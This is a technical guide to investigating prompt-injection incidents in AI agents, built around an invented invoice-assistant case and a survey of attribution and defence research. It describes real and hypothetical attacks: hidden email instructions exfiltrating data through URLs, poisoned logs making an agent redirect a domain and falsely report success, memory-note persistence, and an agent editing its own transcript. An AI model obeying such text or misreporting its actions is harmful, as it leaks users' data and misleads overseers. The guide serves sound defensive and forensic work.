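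In September 2025 the security firm Radware published an attack called ShadowLeak that took advantage of this. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that a user could connect to a Gmail account. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions to find personal data in the mailbox, encode it and add it to the address of a page on the attacker's site. When the user asked the agent to research their mail, the agent read the instructions and opened that address from OpenAI's servers. The stolen data never crossed the victim's network, so the victim's firewall had no record of it.

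Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. The fix blocked that attack but didn't change where the agent's requests came from. If an agent runs in the cloud, its maker's logs may still be the only record of an outgoing request. For example, Speakeasy's *OpenAI Compliance Logs* notes that Codex cloud tasks produce no telemetry on the user's device.

When an agent runs on the user's own machine, the maker's record may be incomplete. Anthropic's transcripts of such sessions show file and network activity only where it appears in a tool call or its result. If the agent starts a program that contacts a website, the transcript may show the command that started the program but not the connection. Network logs from the user's company can show that connection.

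### Hash-chained logs

Someone with write access to a log can remove evidence from it. Local transcripts are especially exposed, because a coding agent that can edit files on a computer may be able to edit its own transcript. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. For each new record, the logging software calculates

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || record_i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a short value of fixed length. In practice, nobody can find two different inputs that give the same value. The symbol || joins two pieces of data end to end. Each hash therefore depends on its own record and, through the previous hash, on all the earlier records.

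Suppose the invoice assistant keeps one record for each of its 48 tool calls, and someone later deletes the hidden text from record 17. The record no longer matches the stored hash h_17, and anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate all 32 hashes from h_17 to h_48. Someone who controls the whole log can do that in moments, so the organisation needs to keep a copy of h_48 where that person can't change it. The organisation can also use the copy to detect whether anyone has removed records from the end, since the shorter chain would otherwise look valid.

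A hash chain can't reveal an event that the software never recorded or a record that was false when the software wrote it. If Microsoft had used a hash chain during the Copilot problem, the hashes would still have matched, because nobody had altered the incomplete log. The same limit applies to the log files that OpenAI describes as "immutable".

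## Checking the agent's tool calls one by one

Once the copies are safe, the investigator can decide whether the user had authorised each of the agent's tool calls. This produces a list of unauthorised operations, but proving that the suspect text caused them takes different methods.

The work goes in this order:

1. Put the events from the trace and the audit logs on one timeline.
2. Mark the exposure point.
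3. Sort the calls into those before it and those after it.
4. Test each later call against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the origin of its arguments.
5. Compare the trace with the logs of the systems the agent acted on.
6. Follow any effects into later sessions and other agents.

A spreadsheet is enough for a single session. Each event gets a row with its time, the record it came from, the tool, the arguments, the result, and the investigator's verdict. The row also includes the reason for the verdict, because someone may challenge it weeks later.

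### The timeline and the exposure point

Records from different systems often show different times for the same event. In the invented invoice case, the trace puts call 17 at 09:02:41 in UTC+1, so a mail server that logs in UTC would show it at 08:02:41. Clocks can also be wrong by seconds or minutes. The investigator can measure the error by comparing the times of an event that appears in both records.

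The suspect text can only influence what the model does after receiving it. This matters when an agent makes several tool calls at once. If the assistant had asked for three emails together, hidden text in one of them couldn't explain why it opened the other two.

Every call after the exposure point needs checking, however late, because the suspect text stays in the context. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a defence called SARA, which marks a session as "exposed" once a tool result contains text urging an action and keeps the mark until the task ends. An investigator has to check past that point, because a memory note can carry the text into the next task.

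The calls before the exposure point still need checking, because the investigator may have missed the first exposure. A mailbox search can return the opening lines of each email, so the text may have reached the model before the agent opened the message. An older memory note or a quoted reply could also have carried it. In a March 2026 playbook, Microsoft describes a less obvious carrier, the part of a web address after the # sign. In its example, a summarising tool puts the whole address into its prompt, including an instruction hidden after the #. Browsers don't send that part to the website, so the site's logs wouldn't contain the instruction, and a saved copy of the page might not either.

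Investigators can search the results of the earlier calls for several phrases from the hidden text. They can also take any odd value in a later call, such as an unknown web address, and look for where it first appeared. Either search may fail. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) labelled the malicious calls in hundreds of logged test attacks, and the labelling rules included an exception for successful attacks in which the injected text couldn't be found in the log.

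In the invoice case, the investigator finds no hidden text in the results of calls 1 to 16. All 16 calls also fit the request, so the exposure point stays at call 17.

### Three questions for each call

For each later call, the investigator asks whether the request needed the action, whether the agent had permission for it, and where each argument came from.

Listing what the task should require before reading the later calls makes it easier to judge fairly whether each call was needed. Someone who has just read a hidden instruction to collect files may think the agent is obeying it whenever it opens a file. The invoice request should require only searching the mailbox, opening the suppliers' emails, reading the invoices, perhaps looking up a supplier's record, and writing the summary.

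Shavit built an automated version of this. A language model receives only the user's request, the developer's instructions and the list of available tools, and plans which tools to call, with what arguments and in what order. Ordinary code then compares each of the agent's calls with the plan. Injected instructions can't add anything to the plan because the planning model never receives the content the agent reads. In one test, a user asked for a summary of a networking event and the email addresses of the other guests, and the plan contained only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contained an instruction to email an outside address. When the agent tried to send that email, the call didn't match the plan.

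Shavit tested the method on old logs from an agent running GPT-4o in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks. Without a defence, 45.7% of the attacks succeeded. Checking only whether a tool was in the plan would have cut that to 10.2%. Adding the argument checks would have cut it to 5.5%, and also checking the order of calls would have cut it to 3.3%.

The full check also flagged at least one call in 40% of the tasks without an attack. In about 15% of the attack-free runs, the agent used a tool that the plan had left out. A call outside the investigator's own list is therefore a reason to look closer, but it isn't yet evidence of an attack. An unusual order of calls is an even weaker sign, since the order check lowered attack success by 2.2 percentage points and flagged another 7.5% of the attack-free tasks.

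An agent can have technical access to a file without having permission to read it. The invoice assistant's credential can open the payroll folder, but the assistant's owner has allowed it to read files only for its current task, so reading payroll data for an invoice summary falls outside that permission. The investigator should check the settings and approvals that applied when the agent made the call, since someone may have changed them afterwards.

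For the arguments, SARA's four categories work well as a checklist:

| Where the value came from | Example for an accounts assistant | Does it support the call? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The date range for "this week" | Yes |
| An earlier step that the request needed | The identifier of an invoice file found by searching | Yes, within the task |
| A harmless default | A limit of 50 search results | Yes |
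| No acceptable source | A new recipient who appears only in a supplier's email | No |

SARA, a defence that reviews tool calls before they run, held attack success to 0.63% or less on two benchmarks. A person checking the calls after the event would use the same categories and ask the same questions, but these results don't measure how well that person would do.

### When only the argument is wrong

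The hardest calls to judge are those that use a permitted tool for a necessary action but have an attacker's value in one argument. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The agent is allowed to make payments and the amount is right, but the account number came from a malicious email. Someone checking only the names of the tools would pass this call.

An automated plan can also miss a malicious argument, because the user's request often doesn't determine what the argument's value should be. In Shavit's plans, 61% of the steps left the arguments open. Even the full check allowed 10.6% of the malicious calls.

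Much office work consists of using values from emails, so rejecting all of them would be too strict. The agent can take details of the task from text it reads, but not a new recipient or action. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The file's identifier has to come from a search result, and the agent may use it. If the same result contains an instruction to send a copy to an outside address, the agent has no authority to follow it.

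This rule doesn't settle the payment example, because an account number looks like a detail of the task. The investigator needs to compare the number with a record that existed before the email arrived, such as the supplier's entry in the accounts system. SARA isn't designed to catch this kind of fraud. It allows tasks to depend on outside facts, so a false account number with no instruction attached could pass.

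Even a trusted record may contain the attacker's value. An agent might copy an address from the suspect email into the contacts list and look it up ten calls later. The trace would then show the address coming from the contacts list. Under SARA's rule, a value gains no authority by reappearing later in the session. The investigator can apply the same rule by following each value back to its first appearance and checking which account last changed the record, and when.

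### Errors that look like obedience

A tool call that the task didn't need may be an ordinary mistake, such as opening the wrong file, even if the agent had just read an injection. Newer models may ignore an injection that would have worked on older ones. When Shavit ran a small live test with GPT-5.2, the injected text reached the agent in all 20 runs, and the agent never obeyed it. The test used one known style of attack, so it is weak evidence of how an agent would respond to text written specifically for that agent.

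A call can also fit the user's request and still serve the attack. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) reports that models judging an agent's behaviour raised false alarms when the agent read every chat channel. The user's task required this, but it was also the first step of the injected goal. The investigator can't tell from the read alone which goal the agent was following, so they have to look at what it did with the contents.

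It makes sense to check the calls that send or change something first, then the reads. Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools into 44 that only read the user's own data, 24 that write or act outside, and one that fetches web pages. Exempting the 44 read-only tools from the check left attack success at the harmful step unchanged at 2.0%. Exempting web fetches as well raised it to 5.8%, because a URL can carry data out.

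Ignoring local reads is a reasonable tradeoff when blocking attacks. But an investigator has to review those reads to find out whose data was in the agent's context when it sent something.

### Comparing the trace with other logs

When a tool reports that an action succeeded, the investigator should check that report against the log of the system the tool acted on. Microsoft's playbook uses Sentinel, the company's monitoring product, to correlate an AI tool's activity with outside web addresses and file access, but an investigator can also match the records for a single session by hand.

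A shared identifier, such as a message ID, is the best way to match a tool call to its log entry. Without one, the investigator can match on the account, file and time. Comparing totals is risky because one tool call may create two log entries, such as a preview and a download, and an extra entry for one call can hide a missing entry for another.

| What the records show | Possible explanations | What to do |
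|---|---|---|
| The event is in both | The action happened | Check that the details agree, including the recipient and file version |
| Only the trace has it | The call failed, the tool reported success wrongly, or the log missed it | Look for the effect itself, such as the file or message |
| Only the other log has it | The trace is incomplete, or a person, another agent or a thief used the same account | Check the IP address, application and session |

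An event, such as a program's connection to a website, can also be missing from both, so the investigator should check the network logs too.

### The six unexplained calls in the invoice case

In the invented invoice case, 25 of the 31 calls after the exposure point fit the request. The other six are four file reads, a web fetch and a memory write. The file store's log lists one more read than the trace does.

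| Finding | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Three reads of files unrelated to invoices | The agent went beyond the request, perhaps by mistake | Which files it opened, and where it got their names |
| One read of payroll data for 60 staff | The data entered the agent's context and was available to later calls | Which fields the tool returned, and whether any later call contains them |
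| One web fetch to an unknown address, with a 1,900-character query string | Data may have left the organisation | What the query string contains, and where the address first appeared |
| One memory write | The attack may continue in later sessions | The wording of the note, and every session that has loaded it |
| One extra read in the file store's log | The trace may be incomplete, or someone else may have used the account | The file, time, IP address and application |

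The agent read the payroll data before the web fetch, so the fetch could have carried that data out, though the read doesn't prove that it did. An agent can send information to a site in the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark. If this query string uses base64, a common encoding that turns every three bytes into four characters, its 1,900 characters hold about 1,425 bytes. That is roughly 24 bytes for each of 60 people, enough for a short name and a salary. It could instead hold full payroll records for a few people, but not for all 60 unless the agent compressed them.

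Long query strings are also common in ordinary links, such as download links that contain a digital signature. The investigator should copy the string from the trace and try to decode it on a computer with no network connection, then compare the result with the payroll file and the other three files. If the string is encrypted, the investigator may not be able to read it. An error page in the trace wouldn't rule out a leak, because the site can receive the full address before it returns the error. Nobody should open the address, because that would send the same data again.

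The saved copy shows what the memory note contains. The note might be harmless, for example a reminder that a supplier sends its invoices as PDFs. A note telling the assistant to check an outside address before each task would be far more serious.

The extra file read could be a retry, a preview or the user opening a file in another window. Until someone explains it, the investigator should treat that file as exposed and the count of 31 later calls as a minimum. If the read came from an IP address that belongs to neither the user nor the agent's service, someone may have used a stolen token. The investigator would then search every log for that address.

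The assistant's summary needs checking too, even though writing it wasn't a tool call. An injected instruction could have made the assistant leave out an invoice or change a supplier's bank details in the summary without making any of the 25 ordinary calls look suspicious. Only comparing the summary with the original invoices would show this.

### Later sessions and other agents

Between call 17 and the discovery at 14:30, the assistant may have started other sessions with the new memory note loaded. Each of those sessions needs its own timeline, with the exposure point at the start, so all its calls belong in the "after" group.

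As well as checking the agent's memory, the investigator should compare its settings and connected tools with an earlier copy. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, researchers from the security firm Tenet presented attacks that used text in logs and error reports to take over agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that attackers could also leave backdoors in an agent's configuration and tools.

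The agent's output can carry the injected text to other agents. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* describes runs in which an agent forwarded an article, including the injected text, to a chat channel. The researchers didn't count this as obeying the injection in their scoring, but it still spread the text to any agent that reads the channel. In the invoice case, the investigator should find out who received the summary and whether it contains any of the hidden text.

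Searching for the injection's exact phrases can miss its effect on a later agent if an earlier one reworded the text. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes a Tenet demonstration in which one AI read a false error report and presented the attacker's fix as its own finding. A coding agent relied on that finding and ran the attacker's software. The search should also include values such as web addresses, account numbers and package names, which are more likely to stay the same when text is reworded.

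The twelve colleagues' assistants all need the same procedure, starting from the point where each one read the email. It is useful to search for the unknown web address and the wording of the memory note, but an assistant that never contacted that address could still have done something else.

### Using a language model to review the trace

Forty-eight calls are few enough to read by hand, but hundreds of sessions are too many. A language model can read long traces quickly and pick out calls for a person to check.

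*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested this approach on 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed every action, it caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. When automatic rules chose which actions the model reviewed, the audit used 69% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes), caught 72.8% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of the safe ones. Some runs were unsafe because of a malicious request or carelessness, so these figures are only a rough guide to prompt injection.

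The version that used rules to select actions for the model to review missed ten unsafe runs that the full review caught. In five of them, the rules skipped the important action. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the record identified only by number, so the rules couldn't check what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the rules selected the relevant actions, but the model judged them too leniently.

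Zhang and colleagues also counted it as a detection when the model's provider refused to process a trace with harmful content. Without these refusals, the cheaper version's detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. In one case, removing the word "silently" from the trace stopped the refusal. If the provider refuses a trace during an investigation, a person has to read that session.

False alarms become a bigger problem when few sessions are unsafe. Suppose ten sessions in 1,000 are unsafe. At the full review's rates, the model would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag about 117 safe sessions, so a person would have to read about 125 sessions to find the eight unsafe ones.

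The rates can also change sharply between datasets. On another set of runs, the cheaper version's false alarm rate was 24.2%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested two small models on a narrower job, spotting injected text in tool results, with false alarms held to 1%. One model caught 64% of the injections on one test set and 15% on another. The other model caught 62% and 8%. A published detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on an organisation's own traces.

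Some reviewers also receive only part of the evidence. Zhang and colleagues shortened ordinary tool output before passing it to the model. The two small models received at most 6,000 characters of each result, so an instruction at the end of a long email could be cut off.

### Checking the reviewer by sampling

The investigator can test a reviewing model on a session that a person has already checked. In the invoice case, the investigator would run the model on the first assistant's trace and count how many of the six unexplained calls it flags. If it misses the web fetch, the investigator shouldn't trust it with the other twelve sessions.

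After that, a person should check a random sample of the calls that the model cleared, without seeing its reasons. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), a study of covert injection attacks, checked its own model judge in a similar way, against human annotations and a second model. The sample gives a rough limit on what the model missed. If a share p of the cleared calls are bad, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n calls is about (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% gives

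p ≈ 3/n

If a person checks 100 of the cleared calls and finds nothing wrong, the investigator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the cleared calls are bad, assuming the person would recognise a bad call.

Three per cent may still be too many, because a single web fetch can leak a file. If all thirteen assistants made 48 calls each and the model cleared 600 of the 624, 3% of the cleared calls would be 18. A person should therefore read every call that sends or changes something and sample only the local reads.

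### Keeping the reviewer away from tools

A trace from a suspected injection contains the suspect text, and a model reviewing the trace may obey it. Ordinary security logs carry the same risk. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that attackers control many of the fields in the logs that security teams give to language models.

SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a demonstration by Tenet in which a firewall blocked a hostile request and recorded its text in a log. An agent asked to review the log then followed the instructions in that text, redirected the company's domain and reported the problem as resolved. Tenet said the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. SC Media identifies the model as Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer Anthropic's newest.

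The reviewing model should therefore be unable to take actions. It doesn't need email, web access, memory or permission to change files, and it should output plain text without live links or images that load automatically. *The firewall blocked the attack* (Churchill, 2026) sets a similar limit for agents that handle security work. They may read logs and draft an incident timeline, but a person approves any change that would be hard to undo.

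Even if the reviewing model has no tools, the hidden text could mislead it into calling a session clean. Shavit's reviewing model isn't given tool results, which keeps out most of the injected text. But it then can't check where a call's arguments came from, and the arguments themselves may contain the attacker's words. An ordinary text search can trace the arguments instead, because it doesn't follow instructions. The model can then help assess whether the request needed each call, while a person makes the final decision.

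## Finding which text caused an action

In the invented invoice case, the assistant read the payroll file after it opened the email with the hidden text, but it also made 25 ordinary calls after that email. The order of events is therefore weak evidence that the email caused the read. The trace could look much the same whether the assistant opened the payroll file because the hidden text told it to or because a search for supplier payments returned that file.

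To find which text caused an action, someone has to change the text and run the agent again, because even a careful reading of the trace can't establish the cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that someone who labels a finished transcript can't tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure. Language models have also done badly at this task. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a best score of about 14% for picking out the responsible step in Who&When, a 2025 collection of failed agent runs. Newer models may score higher, but they would still be working from a transcript of a single run.

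### When tracing is worth the cost

Replaying the invoice session 40 times, with about 30 tool calls each time, takes roughly 1,200 model requests, and someone first has to build harmless stand-ins for the tools. Many investigations don't need replays. If the agent fetched a strange web address that appears only in the hidden text, next to an instruction to fetch it, a text search is enough to find the likely cause. Responders can block the agent and revoke its credentials before they know the cause.

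Tracing becomes worthwhile when several suspect texts could each explain the action, or when someone disputes the explanation. For example, a supplier might reasonably say that the assistant would have opened the payroll file anyway. Tracing is also worth doing before a report names anyone, although it identifies a text and not the person who wrote it.

### Removing the text and replaying the session

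The simplest method is to replay the session with and without the suspect text and count how often the action happens:

effect of the text = P(action | context) − P(action | context without the text)

P(action | context) is the probability that the agent takes the action when it starts from that context. The investigator can't determine this probability from a single session, so they estimate it from repeated runs.

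1. Define the action before running anything. The tool's name isn't enough. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, had models redo single decisions from saved sessions. In 23 of 78 cases the task still passed its final check although the action itself had changed, and in 22 of those 23 the model had called the right tool. In the invoice case, the action to count is a read of the payroll file.

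2. Restore the context as it stood just after the email entered it. Starting immediately before the payroll read would be cheaper, but by then the context contains the agent's own later reasoning, which may already carry the attacker's instruction. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, saw this effect when they cleaned injected text out of an agent's context. Attacks still succeeded 1.75% of the time if they left the agent's earlier reasoning in place, and 0.29% if they masked it too.

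3. Connect the stand-ins. They should return the saved results for calls that appear in the trace and plausible invented data for new ones. The stand-in for web fetching must not contact any site.

4. Run the unchanged context many times, with the original settings. If the action almost never comes back, either the replay differs from the original session in some important way or the action was a rare event. Removing the text can't show much in either case.

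5. Remove the hidden text only, and run the same number of replays. Deleting the whole email would also take away the invoice details, which changes the task. It is worth doing another set with harmless text of the same length in place of the hidden text, in case the length of the context matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp include this kind of placebo among their recommended controls.

In the invented invoice case, the assistant reads the payroll file in 14 of 20 replays with the hidden text and in 1 of 20 without it. The estimated effect is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. The usual normal approximation gives a standard error of

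√(0.70 × 0.30/20 + 0.05 × 0.95/20) ≈ 0.113

and a 95% interval of 0.65 ± 1.96 × 0.113, or about 0.43 to 0.87. That approximation is rough when one of the counts is as low as 1. Combining Wilson intervals, which behave better near zero, gives about 0.36 to 0.81. The effect is clearly above zero on either calculation.

The 0.65 describes repeated runs, but the supplier will want to know what caused the read on one particular morning. The assistant read the payroll file once in the replays without the hidden text and 14 times in the replays with it, so about 13 of those 14 reads are probably due to the text. The text is therefore the likely cause of the original read, though the assistant could have opened the file on its own.

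The investigator can search the same 40 replays for the web fetch and the memory write. Each needs its own count, since the hidden text may have caused only one of them.

### Too few runs, or more than one sufficient text

Five runs with the text and five without it are usually too few. Suppose the assistant reads the payroll file in 3 of 5 replays with the text and in 0 of 5 without it. The difference is 0.6, but the normal approximation gives an interval of 0.17 to 1.03, which includes impossible values because a difference in probability can't exceed 1. Even if the text had no effect, three reads scattered at random over the ten runs would all fall in the group with the text one time in 12. Five runs can also miss a real effect, because an injection that works one time in five will fail in all five runs about a third of the time.

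More runs don't help if either of two texts would have caused the action on its own. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a television release date. The context contains an injected order to answer "April 22, 2025" and an ordinary sentence with the same date. Removing either one barely changes the answer, because the other is still there.

Suppose the invoice email also had an attachment with hidden text of its own. Four sets of 20 replays would separate two very different situations:

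| Hidden text left in the context | Payroll reads if either text is enough | Payroll reads if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Email and attachment | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Email only | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Attachment only | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Neither | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

If either text alone is enough to cause the action, removing one at a time gives an effect of zero for both, which would wrongly suggest that neither caused it. If both are needed, removing either one gives an effect of 0.65, and the two effects add up to 1.30, twice the real total.

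The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoids both errors. It adds the texts to the context one by one in every possible order and averages the change each text makes. If either text is enough, the email raises the probability of the action by 0.65 when it goes in first and by nothing when it goes in second, so its share is 0.325. If both are needed, the email adds nothing when it goes in first and 0.65 when it goes in second, so its share is again 0.325. The shares now add up correctly, but they are the same in both situations, so a report should also include the four counts.

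The number of combinations doubles with every additional text. Ten suspect texts have 1,024 combinations, which at 20 replays each would take 20,480 runs.

### Searching a long context

TracLLM reduces the number of tests by testing groups of texts before single ones. It divides the context into a few large groups and scores each by how much it raises the probability of the output the model gave. It keeps the groups with the highest scores, splits each in half and scores again, until every remaining group is a single text.

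TracLLM can score texts with a modified form of Shapley values. A text often matters only in combination with others. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" does little to support the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie until "Bob is taller than Charlie" is also in the context. Averaging a text's effect over every combination would dilute it, so TracLLM averages only the largest effects, such as the top 20%. Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on six datasets, six models and 13 attacks. In one test, where attackers had planted false passages in a question-answering system, it found 89% of them.

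TracLLM is slow because it runs the model on many versions of the context. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, instead uses attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that indicate how strongly each earlier token affects each new one. A plain average of these weights works poorly because most tokens in a passage contribute only noise and several malicious passages can split the attention between them. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest-scoring tokens in each passage. It also repeats the measurement on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, so that competing passages appear together less often.

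One test used long question-answering contexts of about 11,000 words on average, with the same malicious instruction planted five times. Each method had to pick five 100-word passages:

| Method | Picks that were malicious | Malicious passages found | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 17% | 13% | 192 seconds |
| Trying each passage alone | 94% | 77% | 4 seconds |
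| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 404 seconds |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 81% | 22 seconds |

Removal did badly because four copies of the instruction remained each time. Trying each passage alone did as well as TracLLM at a hundredth of the cost, because any one copy was enough, but it would miss two passages that only work together. (An instruction could straddle two passages, so there were often more than five to find.)

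AttnTrace needs access to a model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide. Wang and colleagues therefore used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to analyse the output of closed models. In attacks on GPT-5 that planted three copies of the malicious text, AttnTrace found 92% of the malicious passages. When the researchers deleted the five passages it selected and ran GPT-5 again, the attack's success rate fell from 60% to zero.

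This suggests that an investigator could use a small open model to shortlist suspect texts, then confirm the shortlist by removing those texts and replaying the task on the agent's own model. There is less evidence for tool calls, since most of these tests involved a model giving a wrong answer, but AttnTrace also did well at finding poisoned memory entries that made a health-records agent take harmful actions.

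*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for the injected text itself, without using the agent's model. It first splits the document into segments wherever the meaning of neighbouring words changes sharply. It then applies a detector based on Mistral 7B to longer and longer stretches from the beginning, to find the first segment that makes the text look like an injection. It sets that segment aside and repeats the search. Finally, it uses a small model, GPT-2, to look for the data that came with the instruction, such as a message to send, by checking whether the segments after an instruction make the rest of the document less predictable.

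Jia and colleagues tested PromptLocate on 4,900 contaminated samples for each of seven attacks, and on 949 tool results from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shavit used. PromptLocate found the injected text more accurately than three methods that score each segment's influence on the output. Those scores are least informative when the injection disrupts the user's task without getting the model to carry out the attacker's task.

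PromptLocate can help find the hidden part of a long email, but it can't show that the agent obeyed the text there. It also isn't designed to find false statements that contain no instruction.

### Causal tests that run before each call

Some defences use the same kind of comparison to block a tool call before it happens. CausalArmor compares how much the user's request and each tool result support the proposed call:

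support from X = [log P(call | context) − log P(call | context without X)] / length of the call in tokens

In normal work, the user's request should have the highest score. If a tool result scores higher when the agent is about to send, write or execute something, CausalArmor cleans that result and has the agent decide again.

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on simulated retail tasks in which the attacker could read the conversation and rewrite the product catalogue in response. CausalArmor cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. The agent's success rate on tasks without an attack fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, and the agent took 38% longer.

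The formula needs exact probabilities, which most commercial interfaces don't supply for a given piece of text. CausalArmor gets them from an open stand-in model such as Gemma 3 12B. In tests, stand-ins with more than 12 billion parameters worked almost perfectly. An investigator could run the same calculation on a saved context without any replays, but the result would describe the stand-in's behaviour and would need checking on the original model.

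*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) works through an ordinary interface. It has the agent's model choose each step a second time, using a version of the context that weakens the commands in outside text but keeps the facts. The proposed call can go ahead if it appears again, but if it disappears or changes substantially, the software treats it as the result of an injection.

Two details of AttriGuard would also improve an investigator's replays. It weakens the commands in the text instead of deleting the text, which preserves facts that the task needs. It also gives the second run the real history at every step, so that small differences in planning don't build up and look like effects of the text. This isolates the text's effect on a single call, but the history still includes any earlier steps that the injection influenced, which is why the invoice replays start at the email.

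AttriGuard stopped every standard attack in tests with four models and two benchmarks, but used about twice the usual number of tokens. He et al. exclude from its scope attacks that only change the agent's written answer. They also exclude cases where users let outside text decide what the agent does, for example by asking it to complete every task in a file that strangers can edit.

### Finding the step where the agent went wrong

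A trace can clearly show the harmful call without showing where the agent decided to make it. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains an injected order to issue a refund. The agent looks up the purchase and decides to refund it, then issues the refund in the next step and writes a polite confirmation.

Causal Agent Replay is software for finding the earlier step that caused an action. It keeps everything before a chosen step fixed, then repeatedly has the model make that decision again and lets the session run to the end. It then compares how often the bad outcome happens.

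Redoing an early, harmless step also redoes the important step that comes after it, so both appear to matter. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. After that point, redoing a step no longer reliably prevents the bad outcome. In the invoice case, this rule would identify when the assistant turned from invoices to payroll, and the investigator could then look at what had just entered its context.

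The evidence for Causal Agent Replay is still limited. Shah tested it on artificial examples with known answers. In one, the outcome was bad only if two steps went wrong together, and the software correctly gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step about zero. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that nobody has validated it on real agents and that Shah doesn't report how often its replays match the original run.

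The methods differ in the access they need:

| Method | What it finds | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and replay | The effect of one text on one action | Ordinary interface, saved context and stand-in tools |
| TracLLM | The texts that contributed most to an output | Output probabilities |
| AttnTrace | The same | Attention weights, from the original model or an open stand-in |
| PromptLocate | The position of injected text | The document, the user's request and small open models |
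| CausalArmor | Whether outside text outweighs the user's request | Output probabilities, usually from an open stand-in |
| AttriGuard | Whether a call survives when commands in outside text are weaker | Ordinary interface |
| Causal Agent Replay | The step that decided the outcome | Ordinary interface or a local model, and stand-in tools |

### Legitimate actions depend on outside text too

All of these methods except PromptLocate measure influence, but outside text often influences an agent's ordinary work too. If a user asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number, the agent has to look it up. The payment would fail without the result of that lookup, even though there was no attack.

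Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases to test whether a score like CausalArmor's changes when a legitimate tool, rather than the user, supplies a necessary detail such as the account number. The action and the user's permission were identical in both versions of each case, but the score moved towards "attack" in all 24 when the tool supplied the detail. This happened with both of the models they used for scoring.

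They also scored an unauthorised version of each action, such as a payment to Mallory instead of Alice. On average, the unauthorised versions looked more like attacks, so the score contains useful information. But the harmless change of source moved the score more than twice as far as changing an authorised action to an unauthorised one. A threshold strict enough to flag none of the legitimate actions caught only 25% of the unauthorised ones with one model and 37.5% with the other.

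In tests by Ahad and colleagues, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It automatically passed many unauthorised calls because they appeared unchanged in the second run. AttriGuard did better when the researchers let the agent continue working on 14 tasks with a conflicting instruction in the outside text, reducing the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. It can evidently be a useful defence, but its verdict on a single call is poor evidence of wrongdoing.

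These were constructed cases, and Ahad and colleagues rebuilt CausalArmor's score from its published description because they couldn't obtain the code. The exact numbers may not apply to other agents. But the basic objection would hold even with better numbers, because measuring what influenced an action doesn't determine whether the user permitted it.

### What an influence result needs beside it

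The investigator therefore has to apply the authorisation test separately, ideally before seeing any influence scores. Having a language model read the influential text doesn't replace that test. Ahad and colleagues tried AgentWatcher, a monitor that applies written rules to the most influential passages. When the outside text agreed with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the request, as injected text usually does, it flagged all 48 actions.

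Investigators can also check whether the email supplied a detail of the task or a new action by adding the necessary detail to the user's request and replaying the session without the email. If the agent still takes the action, the email probably supplied only information. Otherwise, it contributed more than that detail.

In the invented invoice case, the payroll read has already failed the authorisation test. The replays show that the hidden text made the read much more likely. The investigator should also check whether the hidden text asks for staff or payroll files. If it does, all three findings point to the hidden text, and the report can reasonably call it the probable cause. If it asks for something unrelated, the investigator still has to explain how it led to the payroll read.

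### When a replay can mislead

A model's output varies from run to run, even at a temperature of zero, which should remove randomness. Shah attributes this to small rounding differences and to providers processing many customers' requests together. Some recent models don't accept a temperature setting at all. This variation is why a replay needs repeated runs, but repetition can't correct a replay that starts from the wrong state.

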